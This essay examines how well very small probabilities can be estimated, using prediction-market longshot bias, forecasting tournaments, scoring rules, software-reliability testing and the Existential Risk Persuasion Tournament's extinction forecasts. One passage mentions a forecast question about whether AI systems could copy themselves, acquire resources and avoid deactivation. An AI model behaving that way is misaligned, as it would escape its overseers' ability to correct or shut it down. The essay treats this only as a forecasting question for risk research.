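In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 5 cents implies a probability of about 5 per cent, so if prices were well calibrated, people who bought many such contracts and held them to the end would roughly break even. In many betting markets they would lose money, because bets on unlikely outcomes are overpriced. Bets on likely outcomes are slightly underpriced, and economists call this pattern the *favourite–longshot bias*.

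In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied over 300,000 prices from 2021 to April 2025 on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Prices were fairly good predictors overall and became more accurate as a market approached its close. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60 per cent of their money. Ignoring fees, a 60 per cent loss on 5-cent contracts would mean that the event happened 2 per cent of the time.

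Some of that loss may come from Kalshi's rules, which allow trades only at whole numbers of cents, from 1 to 99. If an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, anyone who buys the contract pays at least ten times what it is worth. Kalshi also rounded the fee on each purchase up to the next cent, which adds proportionally more to the cost of a small order of cheap contracts.

A larger set of Kalshi data shows a milder bias. Jon Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* analysed 72.1 million trades and found that 5-cent contracts paid out 4.18 per cent of the time. Buyers of "yes" at 1 cent lost 41 per cent of their stake on average, so those events happened about 0.6 per cent of the time, or once in 170. Becker counted trades, whereas Bürgi and colleagues took at most one price a day for each contract and left out markets that reset every hour. Both found that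 the cheapest contracts were overpriced, but the size of the bias is much less certain than its direction.

On Polymarket, a competing platform, even the direction of the bias depends on how the contracts are weighted. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used records of 588 million trades. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost 19 per cent of the money they spent, although the margin of error around that figure includes zero. They lost 6.3 per cent when every contract was given equal weight, but gained 4.1 per cent when related contracts were grouped and every group was given equal weight.

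These results are compatible because some events have many longshots. If thirty candidates in an election each trade below 10 cents, at most one can win, so the election adds at least 29 losing contracts to the first kind of average but counts only once in the second. An analyst checking someone's extinction estimates would also have to choose whether to count thirty forecasts about thirty ways AI could cause a disaster as thirty tests or as one.

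The bias also varies by subject. On Polymarket, bets on longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sport. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier evidence of a reversed bias in American baseball and ice-hockey betting. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers both Kalshi and Polymarket, points out that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration. Even within a single subject such as weather, according to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), averaging over cheap and expensive contracts can hide opposite movements at the two ends of the price range.

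Long waits also distort market prices. Bürgi and colleagues describe research by Page and Clemen on the former market Intrade, where longshots were overpriced only when the close was well over ten days away. Page and Clemen attribute this to money being worth less when it is paid out later. To bet against a 1-cent contract, a trader has to put up 99 cents for the chance to make 1 cent. If the event is ten years off, the same 99 cents would earn about 48 cents in a savings account at 4 per cent. Hardly anyone will take that bet, so nobody pushes the price down, even when it is far too high.

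A price is also not always the traders' average belief. In a model by Charles Manski, also described by Bürgi and colleagues, traders stake everything they have on the side they prefer. If the price is *p*, their average belief can be anything from *p*<sup>2</sup> to 2*p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>. At a price of 1 cent, that range is from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments avoid the problems of money, but they include far fewer questions, and organisers have little reason to ask about events that almost certainly won't happen. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that when experts gave an outcome little or no chance, it happened about 15 per cent of the time.

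Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later graded much longer-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, were about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The team deliberately excluded any kind of change that happened in less than 5 per cent of cases over 25 years, so the study doesn't test forecasts of rarer events. They also list the study's weaknesses, including small samples and a flawed probability scale.

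Their paper describes how someone can be well calibrated about next year and badly wrong about the next century. A constant, independent risk of 1 per cent a year compounds to 63.4 per cent over a hundred years. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100 per cent. Others in effect average them and answer 1 per cent for the century, which is too low by a factor of 63.

Tetlock's team picked out the first superforecasters in a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and had about 500 questions. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has graded several thousand questions, but it doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1 per cent.

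### Three thousand cases without a failure

Those numbers of questions set a limit on what a record can show, however good the forecaster. Suppose she gives a tiny probability to each of *n* independent events and none of them happens. By the same arithmetic as for humanity's 200,000 years without extinction, the chance of such a clean record drops to 5 per cent when the true rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

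If all 500 of the tournament's questions had been longshots and none had come true, the upper bound on the rate at which such longshots come true would still have been 0.6 per cent. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 resolved cases, and showing that it is no higher than 1 in a million takes about three million.

Even 3,000 cases will usually be too few for a perfectly calibrated forecaster to pass this test. If events she calls 1 in 1,000 really do happen that often, she should expect about three of them in 3,000 cases, and has only a 5 per cent chance of none. With one occurrence, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so she would need 4,700 cases. A record with no occurrences also can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. Measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 30 per cent takes about ten occurrences, or about 10,000 cases.

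The cases also have to be independent. The Kalshi data include 106,209 prices between 1 and 10 cents. That many independent cases might be enough to check probabilities of 1 in 35,000, but up to eleven of the prices can belong to one contract on successive days, several contracts often belong to one event, and the whole data set covers only 12,403 events. Similarly, if one financial crisis could bring down many banks together, forecasts that 3,000 different banks won't fail this year provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent forecasts.

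### How little the scores react

Tournament organisers usually rank forecasters with a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The best-known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, she can expect to score worse than an accurate forecaster by

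(*f* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

Saying 1 per cent when the true probability is 0.1 per cent raises a forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. Saying 50 per cent when the true probability is 40 per cent raises it by 0.01, over 120 times as much. In October 2025, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, and the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101. That gap of 0.020 is about 250 times the penalty for overstating the small risk tenfold. A forecaster who wants to win should therefore spend her time on questions near the middle of the scale.

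The logarithmic score reacts more. Here the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, in units called *nats*. Saying 1 per cent when the truth is 0.1 per cent has an expected cost of

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99),

which is about 0.0067 nats. The reverse error, saying 0.1 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent, costs about 0.014 nats, twice as much, whereas the Brier score treats the two errors alike. If the truth is 1 per cent and she says one in a million, the expected cost is 0.082 nats but still only 0.0001 on the Brier score. Anyone who wants to discourage rash claims of near-certainty should therefore use the logarithmic score.

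People who build AI forecasters already take this into account. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 AI forecasting tournament, 38 per cent of the winning entrants set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts, and among the winners, those who did so tended to score better. A minimum of 1 per cent, for example, would raise every forecast of 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. This worsens the logarithmic score by 0.009 nats whenever the event doesn't happen and improves it by 2.3 nats whenever it does. The minimum therefore improves the average score on these forecasts if more than about 1 in 256 of the events happen, and a program that sometimes misreads a question or relies on an outdated news story could easily be wrong that often.

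Many builders of AI forecasters also correct their programs' forecasts by multiplying the log-odds by a constant fitted to past questions. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 10 per cent becomes 3.6 per cent and one of 1 per cent becomes 0.1 per cent. Most of the questions used to fit the constant will have had moderate probabilities, so applying it to extreme ones is largely extrapolation. AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which ought to help with the shortage of cases. But a capped forecast provides no evidence about probabilities below the cap, and testing very small uncapped forecasts takes as many resolved questions as testing a human's.

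| Evidence | Lowest probability with useful data | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of death (Lichtenstein and colleagues) | about 1 in 200 million a year | known frequencies, not forecasts |
| Odds on two-choice questions (Fischhoff and colleagues) | about 1 in 25 | people were wrong at least this often, even at a million to one |
| Polymarket (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe) | under 10 per cent, as one group | separate returns only for broad price bands |
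| 25-year political forecasts (Tetlock and colleagues) | 5 per cent | rarer changes left out |
| Kalshi (Bürgi and colleagues; Becker) | 1 per cent | lowest price allowed |
| Tournament of 2011 to 2015 | 0.6 per cent at best | about 500 questions |
| Metaculus | 0.1 per cent at best | lowest forecast accepted |
| AI forecasters | the cap, if there is one | few resolved questions at the extremes |

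### Calibration in the tail

Some forecasts are about an amount, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the number of deaths in a pandemic. The forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible amounts, and the catastrophes lie in its *tail*, among the largest values. She can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about the tail, because nearly all the outcomes used to check her forecasts are ordinary.

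Scoring rules can't solve this problem. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe, as with the Brier and logarithmic scores. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can separate the true distribution from one with the wrong kind of tail. Roughly speaking, changing a forecast only at values so extreme that they almost never occur hardly affects its expected score. The paper extends the proof to several scoring rules used together.

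They propose two direct checks instead. The analyst picks a high threshold *t*, such as 50 millimetres of rain. The first check concerns *occurrence*, and compares how often the rain exceeded *t* with how often the forecasts implied that it would. In symbols, with *Y* for the actual amount and *F*(*t*) for the forecast probability of at most *t*, the ratio

P(*Y* > *t*) / E[1 − *F*(*t*)]

should approach 1 as *t* rises towards the largest possible value (E stands for the average over all forecasts). The second check concerns *severity*. On the days that did exceed *t*, the analyst asks whether the excess was as large as the forecasts implied. For each of those days she works out what share of the forecast's distribution above *t* lay below the actual amount. If the forecasts are good, these shares will be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

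A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. One who overstates the probability of every extreme amount of rain by a factor of ten passes on severity but fails on occurrence. Another might know how often each kind of weather occurs, but have no idea which kind to expect today. She passes on occurrence, because on average she gives very heavy rain the right probability. But she fails on severity, because the heaviest rain falls on the days with the worst conditions, and since she doesn't recognise those days, the rain then exceeds the threshold by far more than she forecast.

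The two checks follow the chain rule. The probability of more than 80 millimetres is the probability of more than 50, multiplied by the probability of more than 80 given more than 50. Someone estimating the risk of an extreme pandemic could test the first factor on moderately large outbreaks. To test the second, she needs outbreaks that passed the threshold, and the higher she sets it, the fewer she will have. The threshold *t* increases without limit in the mathematics, but she can test it only as far as her data extend.

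### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met the same limit with aircraft software. Some flight-control systems are supposed to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate this. By the 3/*n* rule, the test would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

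Building a system from two separately written versions of a program does not remove the need for this testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. Multiplying the two rates gives a one in ten billion chance of failure per hour, but only if the versions fail independently, and engineers could confirm their independence to that standard only by testing the combined system for as long as before. The assumption is also doubtful. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program in the 1980s, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the versions share a cause of failure, like the six safeguards in the badly run institution.

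Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using credences. Suppose an engineer starts with no particular view about a program's failure rate, which she expresses by treating all rates as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, her probability that it will run for another *T* hours without one should be

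*t* / (*t* + *T*).

If a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, a tester should think it has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand. If it has run for a year without failing, she should think the probability that it will survive a billion hours is less than 1 in 100,000. She could be much more confident only if she had been very confident before the test began.

Neither pair of researchers claimed that highly reliable software can't exist. An engineer might have good reasons for her initial confidence, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. But her confidence then has to rest almost entirely on those reasons, because the testing adds so little evidence. Likewise, anyone who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at one in a million has to rely almost entirely on other reasons, because decades without one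 are little evidence for a probability that low.

### From short-run questions to a single catastrophe

Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record on short-run questions puts the chance of some existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000. No record of a few hundred questions can directly support that number, but she might still deserve more trust than someone with no record, because looking up base rates and compounding yearly risks correctly help at any horizon. Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy declined faster on topics where experts had no short-range advantage, which suggests that knowledge still helps somewhat with longer-range forecasts.

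Her record bears more directly on an estimate that she has split into stages. Carlsmith's six premises had probabilities between 40 and 95 per cent, a range in which a few hundred questions can test calibration fairly well. If she has given 60 per cent to a hundred independent events and 60 of them happened, her true success rate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. For a catastrophe with six stages of 60 per cent, an error of five points at every stage would change the product by a factor of about 1.6. Someone who estimates a small probability directly can't expect to be nearly that accurate.

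But this works only if she judges the stages of a catastrophe as well as she judges elections and wars, and she has never had feedback on questions like the later stages. Calibration is also a property of a whole set of forecasts, so it depends on who chose the questions. A person could build a flawless record at 1 in 1,000 by giving that probability, every week, to coups in various stable countries. And if the longshot bias in prediction markets changes direction between politics and sport on one platform, with many of the same features and rules, it is hard to say what the bias would be on questions about extinction.

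The size of the laboratory errors doesn't carry over to estimates of catastrophe either. People who gave odds of a million to one were wrong at least once in 25 answers, but this doesn't mean that a catastrophe rated at one in a million has a probability of 4 per cent. They were choosing between two answers, so someone who had misremembered a fact had a roughly even chance of being wrong. A mistake in an argument that extinction is very unlikely doesn't bring the probability of extinction anywhere near one half.

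The effect of random error is the lesson most likely to apply to both, since anyone can make mistakes. The size of the effect depends on how many serious dangers could be mistaken for trivial ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the dangers that experts rate at one in a million really has a probability of 1 in 100, and the rest are rated correctly. The average for the whole group is then about eleven in a million. Astronomers can estimate the share of underrated dangers for asteroids from surveys of the sky, but nobody knows it for a new technology, so nobody can say how far to raise the estimate.

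## What experts and forecasters say about extinction, and how the question changes the answer

The largest organised attempt to estimate the probability of extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, writing with the Institute. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, while the other 15 studied threats to humanity in general. The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

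Everyone estimated the chance of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, in total and from separate causes. They also estimated the chance of a lesser catastrophe, in which at least 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years, and answered some shorter-run questions.

Karger describes the tournament's four stages in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

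The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2100 for being right about extinction, so they used other incentives. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. Participants also had an incentive to predict each other's forecasts, which is hard to do without understanding the other side.

At the end, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent and the experts' was 6 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' was 3 per cent.

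The groups were closer on the lesser catastrophe, to which the superforecasters gave a 9 per cent chance and the experts 20 per cent. If extinction is a later stage of such a catastrophe, the superforecasters' answers imply about a 1 in 9 chance that the catastrophe would go on to kill everyone, and the experts' answers about 3 in 10. These figures are rough because they are ratios of medians. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises were also much more sceptical than he was that enormous damage would lead to a permanent loss of human power.

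### Four months of argument

The discussions hardly changed anyone's mind. Before they began, the median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI were 0.5 per cent among superforecasters and 6 per cent among AI experts. The gap between the groups fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger also doubts that persuasion explains the change, because AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time.

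Some debates barely started. Karger remembers experts citing the forecasts in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters replying that these were just one philosopher's opinions. Fatigue probably contributed too, since 51 per cent of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when the outcome won't be known soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

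The first of these findings also has a more innocent explanation, which is that someone who expects a slow start followed by explosive growth will forecast much the same for the next two years as someone who expects no growth. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to excuse, because it shows that these participants had not learned from the discussions what the others thought.

The Institute later tried again with 22 people who disagreed even more. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely converged. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the disagreement. Learning the answer to even the best of these could be expected to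 narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point.

One of those questions was whether an independent body would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Multiplying the two 1 per cent figures gives 0.01 per cent, so about nine-tenths of their original 0.1 per cent came from futures in which no such conclusion is reached by 2030.

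The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI systems would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction or at least halve the population and leave people much worse off. If the sceptics' 30 per cent were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 per cent would fall before 2100. Their forecast for that period was 0.1 per cent, partly because the question covered a narrower set of outcomes, but mostly, it seems, because they expected the danger to come later. A reader who saw only the 0.1 per cent could easily have concluded that the sceptics thought AI was safe.

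### One in twenty, or one in 15 million

Alongside the tournament, the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. When it asked them for percentages, their median answer for extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent, between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

The Institute then asked the same sample a different version of the question. Respondents first read ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

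| Group and question | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, asked for 1 in X after reading examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, and its median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Some later accounts give 1 in 30 million as the figure for extinction from all causes, but that is the median for extinction from AI. Taken literally, the new median for all causes means that human extinction this century is 50 times less likely than a particular person's death by lightning.

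The second version asked for odds and also supplied examples, and either change could have lowered the answers. People usually see percentages in the middle of the range, as in election forecasts, and see odds such as "one in a million" mostly in connection with lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore write 1 per cent on one form and 1 in a million on the other. The examples also suggest what size of number the researchers have in mind, and the median for extinction was just beyond the odds of a newborn becoming president.

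In a third survey, the Institute kept the odds format but left out the rarest example events, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained on the list. This suggests that the examples affect answers even when the format stays the same, but it doesn't show how much the format contributes on its own. To find out, the Institute would need to give one group odds without examples and another group percentages with examples, preferably using new people, because the original respondents had already answered the question once.

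Karger says the people who picked the lowest number available may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to express that the risk is very low. In the second case, the same belief could produce both 5 per cent and 1 in 15 million, and neither number would measure it well. He gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15 per cent.

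Averaging the public's two answers on a logarithmic scale gives about 1 in 17,000, but the researchers could have changed that figure too by choosing different examples.

Nobody had tried the second version on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave his interview in 2024. An Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed a view of these risks and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. Both reasons are plausible, but a critic replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the new wording lowered the superforecasters' median by three orders of magnitude, half as many as it did the public's, their 1 per cent would become 1 in 100,000.

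The Institute has been working on better methods since the tournament. In a post written with the Institute, Avital Morris describes plans to test whether top forecasters can judge tiny probabilities consistently, and whether they can do so accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. Another plan was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as a lightning strike. Comparing risks is easier than estimating a number, but the public survey shows how much the answers might depend on which familiar risks the researchers choose.

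In 2024 Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that used questions with known answers, such as the chance that lightning or a falling fridge kills someone. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part, and Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a 2025 follow-up to the tournament, still lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

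Morris describes an argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001 per cent from 0.000001 per cent, governments should treat every forecast of 0.000001 per cent as if it were 0.001 per cent. Experiments could show whether forecasters can tell these probabilities apart, at least for ordinary hazards, so policy may depend on the results.

### The spread behind the medians

A median also doesn't show how much the members of a group disagree. Of the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, about half gave answers below 0.4 per cent. On an ordinary graph these answers look like one clump near zero, but some of them differ by many orders of magnitude. The highest estimate in the whole group was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

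The 29 AI experts who answered the same question were less divided. Two gave far lower figures than the rest, whose estimates were spread fairly evenly from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. They disagreed much more about the near future. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal reports that AI experts' estimates for extinction within the next few years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

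People's estimates differ more for the next few years than for the rest of the century. This is because almost everyone thinks the near-term risk is smaller, and the smaller a probability is, the less people have to guide their choice of number. Two experts who both regard extinction by 2030 as practically impossible might write 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion without really disagreeing.

Some participants answered zero, including 10 of the 161 who estimated the probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100. Six of those 10 were superforecasters. Taken literally, a credence of zero is an extreme claim, because no evidence could change it. Most of these people probably meant "too small to bother with". The difference doesn't affect the median, which is the same whether someone answers zero or one in a million, as long as both fall in the lower half. But it matters a great deal to anyone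 who works with logarithms, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The interval around a median can also give a false impression of precision. For total extinction risk by 2100, the top of the 95 per cent interval for the superforecasters' median was only about twice the bottom. That interval shows how much the median might have differed if the Institute had recruited other superforecasters, not how far any of their forecasts is likely to be from the truth.

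### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and that both had done far better than the public. But the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across three tests of language models and one question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent.

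The four results favor the experts, but they are not independent, because faster progress in AI raises the scores on all four questions. The ratio between the two groups' probabilities was between 2 and 4 to 1 on each question. Multiplying each group's four probabilities, as if the results were independent, gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1. The evidence from all four together is probably closer to the ratio for a single question than to 65 to 1.

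The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but progress was slower than either group forecast. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from expecting new technology in general to advance quickly.

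The Institute had hoped that accuracy on these short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found that the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest. According to Morris, people who disagreed strongly about existential risk often made the same short-run forecasts, so this result is only weak evidence that both camps are equally reliable.

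None of the 38 questions tested the later stages of a catastrophe, either. A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will win a gold medal in mathematics may still be wrong about whether it will then kill everyone. The next large group of questions, which includes some on AI's effect on the economy, will resolve in 2030. If humanity survives until then, a forecaster who put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 1 in 10,000 and one who put it at 1 in a billion will both look right.

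### Why the top-ranked threat may look too dangerous

People also use estimates like these to decide which threat is the worst. When the errors are large, the threat ranked first is more likely than the others to be an overestimate, an effect called the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose threat A has a true probability of 0.25 per cent and threat B of 1 per cent. A researcher estimates A at 2 per cent, eight times too high, and B at 1.1 per cent, which is nearly right. She ranks A first only because of her mistake. If she had underestimated A instead, she would have ranked it last and paid it little attention.

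A simple simulation suggests that the effect could be enormous for existential risks. A researcher considers 100 threats, none with a true probability below 1 in 10 million. The probabilities follow a *power law* in which nine in ten lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, nine in ten of the rest lie between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, and so on. The researcher sees each probability only after it has been multiplied by a random error. The error is equally likely to raise or lower the probability, and about two times in three it does so by no more than a factor of 100.

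Over thousands of repetitions, the top threat typically appeared to have a probability of around 1 in 100, while its true probability was around 1 in a million. The median overstatement was a factor of about 60,000. It was about 1,000 with only 10 threats and about a million with 1,000 threats, because a researcher with a longer list has more chances to make one very large mistake.

A rough formula shows what drives this result. Let *τ* be the typical spread of the true probabilities and *σ* the typical size of the errors, both in orders of magnitude. The estimates then have a spread of √(*σ*² + *τ*²). If they follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the highest of 100 will typically lie 2.46 times that spread above the average. On average, a share *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) of its lead comes from error, so the overstatement in orders of magnitude is about

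2.46 × *σ*² / √(*σ*² + *τ*²).

With the simulation's *σ* of 2 and *τ* of about 0.43, the formula gives 4.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 65,000. This is close to the simulated result, even though a power law isn't a bell curve. Other values of *σ* and *τ* give very different answers.

| Spread of true probabilities (*τ*) | Size of errors (*σ*) | Typical overstatement of the top threat |
|---|---|---|
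| 0.43 | 2 | 65,000 times |
| 2 | 2 | 3,000 times |
| 0.43 | 1 | 180 times |
| 2 | 1 | 13 times |

The argument therefore depends on the threats being much more alike than the estimates suggest. The case for a power law is that the sizes of earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow one over some range. But those power laws describe the sizes of events of one kind, whereas the simulation compares the probabilities of different threats, and nobody has data on how those probabilities are distributed.

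Even for a single kind of event, the pattern seen in smaller events may not hold for the largest ones. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits many distributions to deaths in past conflicts. The median estimate of the annual chance of extinction is zero, but the 95th percentile is 5.02 per cent, which the paper rejects as far too high. It also finds that the frequency of conflicts begins to drop abruptly once they kill more than about 0.1 per cent of the world's population in a year, so a power law fitted to smaller wars would overstate how often the largest ones occur.

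The assumed distribution also determines much of the conclusion in advance. Anyone who accepts it is 99.9 per cent sure, before looking at any evidence, that none of the 100 threats has a probability as high as 1 in 100. If they then estimate one at 5 per cent, they should conclude that they have probably made a mistake. The lower limit of 1 in 10 million was chosen so that the top *estimates* would look like published ones. Because of that limit, the lowest estimates need correcting too, and a threat rated at 1 in a trillion must have a true probability at least 100,000 times higher.

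The assumed size of the errors has a different weakness, because it is based on how widely the XPT's participants disagreed, and disagreement isn't the same as error. If one forecaster overestimates every threat by a factor of 100 and another underestimates every threat by the same factor, they disagree by a factor of 10,000 about each one. Yet both rank the threats correctly, and the ranking doesn't exaggerate either forecaster's estimates any further. Disagreement can also understate error, since people who all make the same mistake will agree with each other.

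The XPT gives some reason to think that much of the error is shared in this way. Karger reports that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, perhaps because some people see the world as more fragile than others. The simulation, however, treats each error as independent. If three quarters of the variance in a forecaster's errors applied equally to every threat, the remaining error, which affects the ranking, would have a *σ* of 1 instead of 2, and the formula would give 180 instead of 65,000. The forecaster's estimates could still all be too high or too low by a factor of about 50.

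The curse is most worrying when people compare well-studied threats with speculative ones. In another version of the simulation, estimates for 50 well-studied threats had errors of about one order of magnitude, and estimates for 50 speculative threats had errors of about two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, when the well-studied one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. In *The Precipice*, Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. The simulation doesn't show that he ranked them wrongly, because it gave both kinds of threat the same true distribution, and he had specific reasons for thinking AI more dangerous. But anyone who relies on his ratio should ask how much of it could come from AI being harder to estimate.

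Real rankings can also err in the opposite direction. The motor-accident group correctly ranked heart disease first among the six causes of death in the 1978 study's table, but they also underestimated it most, because their estimates were too close together.

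## The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

Some very small probabilities come from scientific calculations, which can be wrong even though they look much more trustworthy than the judgement most forecasters in the XPT relied on. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should adopt that figure as their own credence, because the chance that the physicists made a mistake is probably much larger than one in a billion.

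Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the physicists' argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, their argument is either sound or unsound, so P(X) is the sum of P(X and A) and P(X and not A). Applying the chain rule to each of these gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The physicists have calculated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example, a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Her credence should then be

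10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>,

or one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so she would have reached the same answer if they had calculated one in a trillion, or concluded that a catastrophe was impossible.

One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate. Subtracting P(X | A) from both sides shows when it does:

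P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

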